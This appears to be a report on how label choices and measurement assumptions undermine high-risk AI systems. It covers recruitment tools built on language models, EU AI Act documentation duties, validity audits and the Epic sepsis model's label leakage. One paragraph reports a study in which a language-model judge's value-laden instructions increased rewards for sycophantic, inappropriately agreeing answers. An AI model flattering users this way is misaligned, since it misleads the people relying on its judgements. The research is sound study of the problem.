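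Annotators' errors may lean mostly one way. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the other half did, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Nobody has established that the verdicts are better without them. Consistency checks also miss annotators who misread a question the same way each time. One annotator may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. To discover this, a developer has to interview annotators about how they understood the question, or analyse whether different groups use the scale differently.

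A high-risk system's own feedback button can introduce the same weakness. If the care company's managers could give the tool's summaries of applicants a thumbs-up, they might do so when a summary matched their first impression. The ratings would then be a poor label for whether the summaries are accurate, although they would be a reasonable guide to whether managers like the tool.

### Labels written by a language model

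Human annotators are slow and expensive, so many developers now use language models to label data. These models are trained on text that people wrote, and they can reproduce the writers' prejudices as well as their knowledge.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations on pairs of short texts, one in standard American English and one in African American English. Each pair had the same content, so differences in content could not explain differences in the labels. On average, the models described the African American English version as professional 77 percentage points less often and judged its writer hireable 31 points less often. Eighteen of the 19 models rated it as more toxic. Applicants to the care company describe their experience in their own words, so these results are a strong reason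 not to have a model label their answers for professionalism.

When Törnberg changed only the name in a short biography, every model rated people with Arab or Black names as more hireable than people with white names. Training against a well-known form of discrimination may have overcorrected for it. A developer who tested a labelling model only by swapping names would conclude that it did not disadvantage Black applicants, and would miss the large penalty for dialect.

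Instructions affect the labels that models give, as they do with people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a model acting as judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small language model on the judge's scores. Instructions that emphasised these values led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked the values to produce it, but a developer could easily write an instruction such as "reward supportive answers" without noticing the assumption in it.

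Models also represent disagreement poorly. Inoshita and colleagues had four models label 2,000 of the Reddit comments 40 times each, then compared the spread of their answers with the spread among people. The match was worst where people disagreed most. Models did best on emotions with obvious vocabulary, such as gratitude, and worst on those that depend on context, such as approval. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), in which five people labelled each turn of a conversation, also found that a model matched the most common human label more often when more of the people agreed.

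*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a model to classify how chatbots respond to disagreement and carefully checked its labels against those of two experts. One expert labelled 320 responses, chosen to cover every type of task and challenge, using the same written definitions as the model. The second labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the model's. The agreement between the experts gave the researchers a standard for judging the model, since a model can hardly be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other. Where the experts agreed, the model matched them in 84% to 96% of cases on most questions, but in only 45% on one question with four possible answers. When the researchers reduced that question to whether the chatbot had kept or dropped its claim, the figure rose to 85%, so the model's labels were reliable enough for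 the simpler question but not for the original one.

Another method, the Alternative Annotator Test, leaves out each human annotator in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the other annotators at least as well as that person does. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes both this test and a 2024 study that concluded that models cannot replace people for annotating fairness tests.

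Both checks use people's labels as the standard, so neither will reveal a prejudice that the people share with the model. Törnberg thinks small comparisons with human labels are unlikely to reveal the dialect effect. A random sample may also contain few texts in the dialect. Comparing labels with a second model's is no safeguard either, because all 19 models showed bias in the same direction on professionalism. The care company would need to write pairs of answers that differ only in dialect and check whether the labels change.

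### High-risk systems built on a general-purpose model

A company can build a recruitment tool without training a model. It can send each CV to a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, and ask for a score. The supplier trained that model on text that was not collected for any single use, such as measuring suitability for a job, and usually on preference ratings as well.

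Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through this case with a bank's developers and compliance staff. They turned Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and the annex on technical documentation into 488 questions for the provider of a tool that uses another company's model without further training. Their questions on Article 10 cover only the testing data, which follows from paragraph 6 of that article if the paragraph applies whenever the provider trains nothing. A stricter reader could object that the system still depends on a trained model, even if another company trained it.

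Ten of the questions cover the assumptions in point (d). The provider must say which parts of a CV it treats as signs of future performance, whether it assumes that similar qualifications from different countries are equivalent, and whether the test data measure competence directly or through proxies. It must also explain how the target label represents the system's intended purpose. These are good questions, but a provider can answer them all without knowing anything about how the model was made.

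The provider knows much less about the model itself. Under Annex XI, the supplier must document the model in detail, including the assumptions it made and the reasons for its main design choices, but only the EU's AI Office and national authorities receive this documentation. Companies that build on the model receive the shorter documentation in Annex XII, which gives general information about the model, its development and the origin of its data. So the supplier may have written down the relevant assumptions in a document that the recruitment company has no right to see, even though the company is still legally responsible for showing that its tool complies.

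The table shows what a recruitment company can normally state and what it cannot. The row on fine-tuning (further training on the company's own examples) goes beyond the case that Punzi and colleagues studied.

| Part of the system | What the company can state | What it usually cannot state |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Where the CVs came from, who scored them and what the scores stand for | Whether the base model had already seen similar material |
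| Fine-tuning data | The label, the annotators and their instructions | How far the base model's earlier training still affects the scores |
| Instructions to the model | Which qualities it asks the model to score, and why | What the model treats as evidence of those qualities |
| Base model's text | What the supplier discloses about its origin | Which people and circumstances it represents |
| Base model's preference ratings | Whatever the supplier publishes | Who gave them, and what they understood by "helpful" |

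On any natural reading, Article 10 covers the data a company uses to fine-tune a model, and the company can document those data as fully as it can its personnel files. But the company learns nothing new about the base model by fine-tuning it. If the fine-tuned model still marks down applicants who write in a dialect, the company may find nothing in its own examples to explain why.

Contracts could narrow the gap. Article 25(4) requires suppliers and providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The AI Office is supposed to recommend voluntary terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not yet published any. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes a voluntary documentation form, which largely keeps the same division between authorities and customers. A large bank may be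 able to negotiate for more information, but a company with 40 care homes probably can't.

The company can still test how the model behaves. Punzi and colleagues suggest removing one element of a CV at a time and recording how the score changes. If scores drop when the company deletes the name of an applicant's school, it learns that the name affects the score, although not why. The company can also choose a task whose output it can check. For example, if the model copies the dates of earlier jobs from each form into a table, a manager can compare the table with the form, whereas the form contains nothing to compare with a score for patience.

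## How to test the assumptions before the system is used

Most developers test a model on records they kept out of its training. The care company's data team could set aside a random fifth of the personnel files, train on the rest, and count how often the model correctly predicts who left within 12 months. This would show whether the model has found patterns that recur across the company's files or has only memorised the ones it trained on. The test can't establish whether leaving early reflects poor work, because the files set aside use the same flawed label. As Mukundan and colleagues point out, splitting one dataset at random can leave the same artefact in both parts.

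Such a test can even favour the wrong model. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 past hires left within a year, and 120 of those leavers and 35 of the stayers could not do the job. A "leaving model" forecasts every departure correctly, and a "competence model" identifies exactly the people who could not do the job. Scored against the label, which records who left within a year, the leaving model is 100% accurate. The competence model is wrong about 180 capable leavers and 35 incapable stayers, so its accuracy is 78.5%, compared with 70% for a model that predicts nobody will leave. A team that chose by test score would reject the competence model, even though it identifies poor performers perfectly.

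The team can make the test harder by holding back ten whole homes, or the latest year of hires, instead of a random fifth of the data. This checks whether the patterns hold in places or times outside the training data. But the label still comes from payroll dates, so the team needs evidence from another source to find out what the label measures.

### Three kinds of validity

Researchers distinguish three claims that such evidence might support. Construct validity concerns what the label means, such as whether leaving early reflects poor work. Internal validity concerns whether the evidence supports the relationship a developer claims in the setting studied. External validity concerns whether the result holds for other people, places and times. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) applied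 all three to predictive models, using child welfare and bail as its main examples.

Writers disagree about what internal validity means. Coston and colleagues require a defensible causal relationship between the inputs and the label, though it can be indirect. For example, race helped to predict deaths from COVID-19, plausibly because it affected access to healthcare. Mukundan and colleagues use the term more broadly and point out that a symptom can support a diagnosis even though the disease causes the symptom. The broader meaning is enough for forecasting an outcome, but a developer who wants to change the outcome needs the causal one.

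A missing variable shows what can go wrong. Suppose that living far from work raises an assistant's chance of leaving by 5 percentage points, and working at a home with no late bus raises it by 20. Suppose also that 60% of assistants who live far away work at such homes, compared with 30% of the others. If the records don't show which homes have a late bus, distance will appear to matter more than it does:

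apparent effect of distance = 5 + 20 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 11 points

The 11 points may forecast departures well as long as the bus timetable stays the same. They are poor evidence that distant applicants lack commitment, since the timetable accounts for more than half the apparent effect.

The idea of testing a construct comes from a 1955 article by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Qualities such as anxiety have no perfect measure to check a new test against, so they proposed writing down a theory of how the quality should relate to other qualities and to things people can observe, then testing its predictions. If competence means what the care company thinks, assistants who lack it should make more mistakes with medicines, improve with training, and be about as common on night shifts as on day shifts. Each prediction that holds adds some support, but a failed prediction is harder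 to interpret because the measure, the theory or the study could be at fault. Construct validation therefore has no single pass mark, and a developer has to judge the evidence as a whole.

Coston and colleagues suggest starting with a protocol in which a team describes the decision, then considers construct, internal and external validity, and finally weighs these against other concerns such as efficiency. In the most useful part, the team decides what it would ask an oracle that could answer any question about the future. In child welfare, staff might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The team then compares that answer with the outcomes on file and identifies the people for whom the two are most likely to differ. One outcome on file is a second call to the child protection hotline, but families of colour and poorer families are more likely to be reported again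 whatever the true risk.

Coston and colleagues prefer open questions to a pre-release checklist because they think a checklist encourages teams to assume that release will follow. They present the protocol as an outline that still needs detailed questions and feedback from practitioners. Teams can therefore use it to organise a discussion, but it has no record of preventing failures.

### The US guidelines of 1978

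US regulators turned similar ideas into practical rules decades before machine learning reached hiring. The law firm NT Lakis reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Civil Service Commission adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The guidelines set out how an employer can defend a hiring test that screens out some groups more than others.

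The Code of Federal Regulations' *General standards for validity studies* (2008) accepts three kinds of study. A criterion-related study checks whether test scores are related to performance at work. A content study checks whether the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study deals with an underlying quality, and such a study needs evidence linking the test to the quality and the quality to important work behaviour (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). The care company's brief addressed neither link. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* describes construct validation as an "extensive and arduous effort" involving a series of studies. Employers don't have to hire people just to make a criterion-related study possible (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000).

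The guidelines may soon be withdrawn. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rely on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination. The Justice Department objected that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent, and that this pressured them to discriminate by race. The EEOC then planned to rescind the guidelines through a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

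Title VII has not changed, so an employer may still have to show that a test relates to the job. According to the National Law Review, courts may keep using the guidelines' principles to decide whether it does. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed the guidelines from its rules for federal hiring in July but kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related and based on sound job analysis.

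### Expert review and repeated measurement

Expert review comes first because it costs little and can rule out a poor label before the team pays for a study. The care company might ask experienced carers, a nurse and a few relatives of residents to list what competent work includes, such as moving residents safely, giving medicines correctly and noticing illness. They would then mark which parts a proposed label could reflect. If "left within 12 months" reflects almost nothing on the list, the team can drop it.

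A favourable review proves much less than an unfavourable one. Coston and colleagues treat face validity, meaning that a measure looks right, as necessary but not sufficient for the measure to be valid. The panel's written definition of "could not do the job" is useful for longer than the review itself, because other reviewers can apply it to past employees.

The next test is whether those reviewers agree. Suppose two experienced care supervisors independently read the files of 100 leavers and 100 stayers. The company has removed leaving dates, so that knowing who left doesn't sway them. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who call nearly everyone capable will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

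kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The table assumes that each supervisor is the harsher one in half of the disagreements.

| Supervisors' judgements | 100 leavers | 100 stayers |
|---|---|---|
| Both judge "could not do the job" | 34 | 2 |
| Both judge "could do the job" | 50 | 92 |
| They disagree | 16 | 6 |
| Observed agreement | 84% | 94% |
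| Agreement expected by chance | 51% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.67 | 0.37 |

The supervisors agree more often about stayers, but only because nearly all stayers look capable. Each supervisor judges five stayers unable to do the job, and they agree on only two. If they had picked the five at random, they would usually agree on none, so the judgements carry some information, though not enough to rely on. The company could also give the same supervisor some files again a month later to see whether their judgements are stable.

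Coston and colleagues describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. If trained supervisors can't agree on who was competent, the company can't show that any label in the files measures competence.

### The label audit

The supervisors discuss the files they disagreed about and settle on a verdict for each. They conclude that 40 of the 100 leavers and 5 of the 100 stayers could not do the job. The company can now compare its label with another measure of the same construct. Psychologists call this comparison a test of convergent validity.

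The samples contain equal numbers of leavers and stayers, but only 30% of all past hires left within 12 months. The team therefore has to scale each result to the size of the group it came from. For every 1,000 past hires, 40% of 300 leavers is 120, and 5% of 700 stayers is 35.

| Per 1,000 past hires | Could not do the job | Could do the job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left within 12 months | 120 | 180 | 300 |
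| Stayed | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 155 | 845 | 1,000 |

Three figures follow from the table:

- The true rate of people who could not do the job is 155/1,000, or 15.5%.
- The label's sensitivity, the share of those people whom it marks, is 120/155, or about 77%.
- Its specificity, the share of capable people whom it leaves unmarked, is 665/845, or about 79%.

A team that forgot to scale the samples would count 45 cases in 200 files and report a rate of 22.5%. It would also overestimate the label's sensitivity, at 40/45, or 89%.

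Sensitivity and specificity near 80% don't show how often the label is wrong about the people it marks, which is the figure that matters most to an applicant. If the company reads the label as a sign of incompetence, it is wrong about 60% of leavers, because 180 of the 300 people marked could do the job. Capable people greatly outnumber the others, so even a modest error rate among the 845 capable people produces more false alarms than correct marks.

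All these figures come from samples, so each has a 95% range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 such samples. The range is about 31% to 50% for the leavers and about 2% to 11% for the stayers. Combining them puts the true rate between roughly 11% and 20%. Specificity is fairly certain, at about 76% to 81%, but sensitivity could be from about 59% to 89% because it depends heavily on five stayers who each represent seven people in every 1,000. If the supervisors read 400 stayers' files and found 20 who could not do the job, the range for sensitivity would narrow to about 68% to 85%.

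Those ranges assume that the supervisors' verdicts are correct. The disputed files show roughly how much that assumption matters. The true rate would be 11.6% if the company counted only people whom both supervisors had independently judged unable to do the job, and 20.6% if it counted everyone whom at least one supervisor had judged unable. The judgement calls therefore add about as much uncertainty as the sampling. Reading more files would not reduce this added uncertainty, but a clearer definition of "unable to do the job" might.

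The supervisors' verdicts can also share a fault with the label. Coston and colleagues repeat a warning that a second measure may have similar limitations to the one being tested. For example, the file on an assistant who left after six weeks contains little, so supervisors may rely on a manager's parting complaint. Supervisors need a "can't tell" option, and the team should report how often they used it. The audit also covers only people the company hired, so it doesn't show how well the label would work for applicants whom managers rejected.

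### Separation from other qualities, and later outcomes

A good measure of competence should not correlate with things unrelated to competence. Coston and colleagues give the example of social intelligence, which researchers struggled to establish as a separate quality because its measures correlated so closely with mental alertness. The care company can test for this kind of problem, known as a lack of discriminant validity, by checking whether its measure of competence correlates with working hours.

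Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 past hires worked days and 400 worked nights, and that supervisors judged 15.5% of each group unable to do the job. Within 12 months, 22% of the day staff and 42% of the night staff left. Across all 1,000, leaving has a correlation of 0.44 with being unable to do the job and 0.21 with working nights. If leaving measured only competence, the second correlation should be close to zero. The test shows that something other than competence affects the label, but finding out what requires asking people why they left. The test also detects only the influences that somebody thought to check.

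Developers can test a measure by checking whether it predicts later outcomes. Coston and colleagues describe a study of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the risk that a child will be removed from home after a report of maltreatment. Children with higher scores were also more likely to go to an emergency department or hospital with an injury. The study's researchers argued that removal was therefore a reasonable proxy for harm. Hospital records are good evidence because the child welfare agency didn't produce them. They don't show that removal captures every kind of harm, since neglect often causes no injury that needs treatment.

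This test is difficult for the care company because people who leave produce no later records at its homes. The company can still check the model's scores among those who stayed. If a forecast of leaving also measures competence, stayers with high scores should fail later medicine-handling assessments more often than stayers with low scores. If the two groups fail equally often, the company has little reason to treat the score as a measure of competence. That result would not be conclusive, because some of the least competent people would already have left.

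Before using the tool, the company could also have it rank new applicants without showing managers the results. Three months after each person was hired, trained assessors would observe them. This takes longer than analysing old files, but it tests the tool on current applicants with a measure that doesn't come from payroll. The rankings also wouldn't affect managers' decisions, so a bad ranking would harm nobody.

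### Comparison across groups

A label can work much worse for some people than its average error rate suggests. In the same example, the supervisors' verdicts break down as follows.

| | Day staff | Night staff |
|---|---|---|
| Past hires | 600 | 400 |
| Could not do the job | 93 (15.5%) | 62 (15.5%) |
| Of these, left within 12 months | 72 (77%) | 48 (77%) |
| Could do the job | 507 | 338 |
| Of these, left within 12 months | 60 (12%) | 120 (36%) |
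| All who left | 132 (22%) | 168 (42%) |

The label's sensitivity is the same on both shifts, but it wrongly marks 12% of capable day staff and 36% of capable night staff as not capable. A model trained on this label will rate night staff lower. If 12 applicants for a vacancy want day shifts and 8 want nights, and their forms are otherwise alike, all ten interviews will go to people who want days.

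The effect on ranking can be larger than the averages suggest. For an applicant with a given chance of being unable to do the job, the expected label is:

chance of leaving = 0.77 × chance of being unable + false alarm rate × chance of being able

A day applicant with a 40% chance of being unable to do the job gets a score of 0.77 × 0.40 + 0.12 × 0.60, or about 38%. A night applicant with a 5% chance gets 0.77 × 0.05 + 0.36 × 0.95, also about 38%. The model would rank them equally. The calculation assumes that the error rates are the same for everyone on a shift, which the company would have to check.

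A standard fairness test would miss all this because it measures errors against the label. A model that forecast every departure correctly would make no errors on either shift and so pass. This is why Coston and colleagues call validity a prerequisite for fairness.

The audit's 200 files would probably be enough to signal a problem. About 24 of the 44 day-shift leavers and 16 of the 56 night-shift leavers would prove unable to do the job, a gap too wide for chance to explain easily. But only about five stayers would prove unable to do it, perhaps three on days and two on nights, which is too few to support the finding of equal sensitivity. Comparing homes, or applicants of different ages, would need still more files.

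Comparing groups only among people already selected can also understate the differences between them. Coston and colleagues describe lending research in which differences in predictive performance between groups looked notably smaller among approved borrowers than among all applicants. In research on police stops in New York, groups could have equal error rates among the people stopped and still have significantly different rates among the city's residents. Equal error rates among the care company's past employees would therefore be weak evidence of equal error rates among its applicants.

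### Retraining on a second label

The company also needs to know whether a different label would change who gets an interview. The method follows researchers' retraining work on health costs. The team trains a second model of the same type on the same records and inputs, but replaces "left within 12 months" with another label, such as "failed probation". It then has both models rank the same applicants.

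Suppose the team uses forms from 100 past vacancies. Each model fills 1,000 interview places, and 620 of those places go to the same people. Some of the 380 differences may be due to chance in the training data. To measure this, the team trains the original model again on a different random sample of the files. If the two versions share 850 places, chance accounts for about 150 differences, and the new label probably accounts for most of the rest. The team should repeat the check for the probation model, because fewer people fail probation than leave, and a model trained on fewer examples of the outcome gives less stable rankings.

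The team then checks which applicants gain or lose an interview when the label changes. If 40% of all applicants wanted night shifts, but 60% of those who lose an interview under "left within 12 months" did, the team has found the same distortion in a different way. A large overlap between the two shortlists is reassuring only if the labels could fail for different reasons. Short staffing can distort both labels, because it drives people to leave and may lead managers to pass nearly everyone on probation.

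The company can learn from retraining how much the selections depend on the choice of label, and so how much it is worth spending on an audit. If both models picked nearly the same people, the choice would make little practical difference. Retraining can't establish which label is better.

### Finding the error rate that would change the decision

Some uncertainty will remain after every test. A sensitivity analysis asks how wrong an assumption would have to be before the company should decide differently. (It is unrelated to a label's sensitivity, despite the name.)

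Suppose the company will use the ranking to decide who gets an interview only if better-ranked people are more often able to do the job. In files kept out of training, 20% of the better-ranked half left within 12 months, compared with 40% of the worse-ranked half. In the audit as a whole, 40% of leavers and 5% of stayers could not do the job. If the same rates hold in each half, 12% of the better-ranked half and 19% of the worse-ranked half could not do the job, so the tool seems to help.

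That conclusion assumes that leavers are alike in both halves. They may not be. People may rank badly because they want night shifts or live far from a late bus, and such people often leave for reasons unrelated to their work. Let x be the share of worse-ranked leavers who could not do the job. For every 1,000 past hires, the worse-ranked half contains 200 leavers and 15 incapable stayers. The better-ranked half contains 20 incapable stayers and whatever remains of the 120 incapable leavers. The halves are equally competent when:

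200x + 15 = (120 − 200x) + 20

x = 125/400, or about 31%

The ranking stops selecting for competence if 31% of worse-ranked leavers were unable to do the job, instead of 40%, and below 31% it favours the less competent half. This margin is small, and the figure among night staff in the example is 29%. A tool that ranked people only by shift would reduce departures without improving competence.

The audit can't rule this out. With 200 files split between the two halves, the 7-point difference in competence has a 95% range from about −1 to 15 points. The company would need roughly three times as many files to have a good chance of settling the question. The existing audit would have been large enough if the tipping point had been 5% instead of 31%, so it makes sense to calculate the tipping point before deciding how many files to review.

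### Rules for narrowing or stopping

Once the results are in, people can pick a figure that supports the decision they already favour. A manager who wants the tool can point out that leavers were eight times as likely as stayers to be unable to do the job, and a critic can point out that three in five leavers were capable. Both are true, and which should decide the matter depends on how the company weighs harm to residents against the loss to capable applicants. The company can make that judgement more honestly before it sees the results.

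Mukundan and colleagues want developers, where feasible, to set evidence standards before testing. They offer no universal threshold because the right one depends on how serious and reversible the errors are, who bears them, and what the alternatives are. Article 9 of the AI Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The table lists the four findings Mukundan and colleagues distinguish, along with rules the care company might adopt for them.

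| Finding | Response | The care company's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning or measure | Reformulate or withdraw it | If kappa stays below 0.6 after the supervisors rewrite their definition, drop any claim about competence |
| The meaning is clear but the evidence is too weak | Gather more, narrow the use or hold off | If the range for the difference between the two halves includes zero, nobody loses an interview because of the ranking |
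| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use | If forecasts of leaving hold up in ten homes kept out of training, use them to plan recruitment |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend the use and reconsider past decisions | If fewer than half of leavers were unable to do the job, or false alarm rates differ by more than 10 points between shifts, stop reading the label as a sign of incompetence |

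The company's results would trigger most of these rules. Kappa was only 0.37 for stayers, so the supervisors have to rewrite their definition. The range for the difference between the halves includes zero, only 40% of leavers were unable to do the job, and the false alarm rate differs by about 24 points between shifts. The label fails as a measure of competence, but the company can still use it to estimate next year's vacancies, provided the forecasts prove accurate in the ten homes.

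Mukundan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about an employer that wants to reject applicants automatically when a model predicts they will leave within a year. They think the employer should withdraw the claim about diligence, including from the reasons it gives applicants and the guidance it gives managers. They also think it should not reject applicants automatically until it has evidence about all applicants, not only past hires, and about whether doing so improves recruitment.

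Fixed rules can be a problem when a study turns up something nobody planned for. The supervisors might discover that one home had recorded agency staff as employees, which would distort every figure from that home. The company should be free to correct the data and amend a rule, but it should record the date and reason, and someone who doesn't depend on the tool's release should approve the change.

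## What happens when the use changes but the data do not

After its tests, the care company could defend only one use of its forecasts of which employees will leave, estimating next year's vacancies. But the software still produces a score for each employee. A manager with three places on an expensive training course could use the scores to choose the assistants who seem likely to stay. The model and its data would be the same, but the manager would be relying on the untested assumption that people with high scores would leave even if the company trained them.

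The evidence for a measurement assumption comes from particular people, records and decisions, so the assumption can fail when any of these change. Five changes could affect the vacancy forecast:

- New site: the company buys ten homes in a city where a hospital also recruits care assistants, and staff there leave sooner than people elsewhere who gave the same answers on the form.
- New population: the company starts recruiting abroad, and the new staff rarely leave in the first year because their visas depend on the job.
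- New recording practice: payroll begins to enter a leaving date when someone moves to a sister home.
- New action: managers withhold training from people with high scores, and some of them leave because of it.
- New purpose: managers use the scores to choose shift leaders, although staying in a job is weak evidence of being able to lead.

Tracking accuracy would reveal only some of these changes. The first two would make the forecasts visibly worse, though the company would need 12 months of records to be sure. The payroll change would look much the same, and the data team might retrain the model when it should have corrected the column. Withholding training would make the forecasts look better, because it helps cause the departures they predict. For shift leaders, the company would have no outcome to compare with the scores.

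### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AU-ROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

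*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the university's own hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%), and the model's AU-ROC was 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), a sensitivity of 33%. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

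The label accounts for part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan statement that Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. Epic had also set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Hospitals bill differently, and clinicians miss some cases and recognise others late. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that another study, by Cull and colleagues, defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AU-ROC of 0.83. Cull's study used different patients, but its result suggests that the model did well when tested against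 a definition close to the one used in training.

The training label for Epic's sepsis model would have suited a hospital that wanted to forecast how many patients its doctors would treat for sepsis. But hospitals bought the model for early warning, which requires finding patients with sepsis before their doctors do.

The inputs made the timing problem worse because they included antibiotics. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics, the model's score rises at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 11:00. A test that counts every score before 11:00 will record a 45-minute warning, although the doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Researchers call this label leakage. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured its effect using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They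 treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

| Scores included in the test | AU-ROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
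| Before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. Some of its data probably encode clinicians' suspicions, according to Jenna Wiens, who led the research (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*, 2024).

Leakage explains only part of the fall. Records also contain less information early in a stay, so Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model without clinicians' orders. Its AU-ROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so scarce early data may account for more than half of the drop. The test also used each patient's highest score up to the cut-off. This could lower the model's AU-ROC, because patients who stay for days without sepsis have more chances to get a high score than patients whom doctors treat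 within hours. But a hospital that wants early warning still has a problem if the model flags only one case in five before clinicians act.

Epic disputed the 2021 results. Jercich reported the company's argument that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. The company also said that in live use the model would probably have found the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. In *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), Epic stressed that models need tuning to each setting and that it gives hospitals a tool for checking performance locally. The threshold argument is fair for alerts, but it can't explain the low AU-ROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. After the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study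 finds*) that organisations with different workflows had published positive results.

Some of those results are encouraging. Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after one organisation introduced alerts from the model. Dutta and colleagues warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff looking harder for sepsis may have recorded milder cases. Deaths per recorded case would then fall even if no additional patient survived.

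### A second version and four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. The company changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and let each hospital system train the model on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version had an AU-ROC of 0.82 to 0.92 and outperformed the old one at all four. The range was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the study counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

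The original version is an unusually clean test of transfer between settings because its coefficients were fixed. Its AU-ROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar study of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients.

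Local training did not remove these differences. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the new version, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. At the 60% setting, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The new version also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. For this reason, Wong, Currey and colleagues had to exclude about 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. How quickly a hospital runs a blood test therefore affects how many patients the model can help.

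Settings can also differ within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) found that 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant link to sepsis in the emergency department, but 37.7% did in intensive care. Some of that difference may come from differences in the number of patients in each department.

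The choice of definition still matters. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version at a Massachusetts hospital group for almost six months without showing clinicians the scores, then judged the same scores by three standard definitions of sepsis. The number of cases among 198,494 encounters ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AU-ROC from 0.85 to 0.94. They report no significant loss of performance before treatment began. But under the consensus definition, the AU-ROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, so the model's performance may still depend partly on clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

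The consensus definition may also set the onset too late for early warning. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before that onset. In Massachusetts, the model's median warning came 3.4 hours before onset. The figures come from different patients, but they suggest that many warnings could arrive after a clinician reviewing the case would have started antibiotics.

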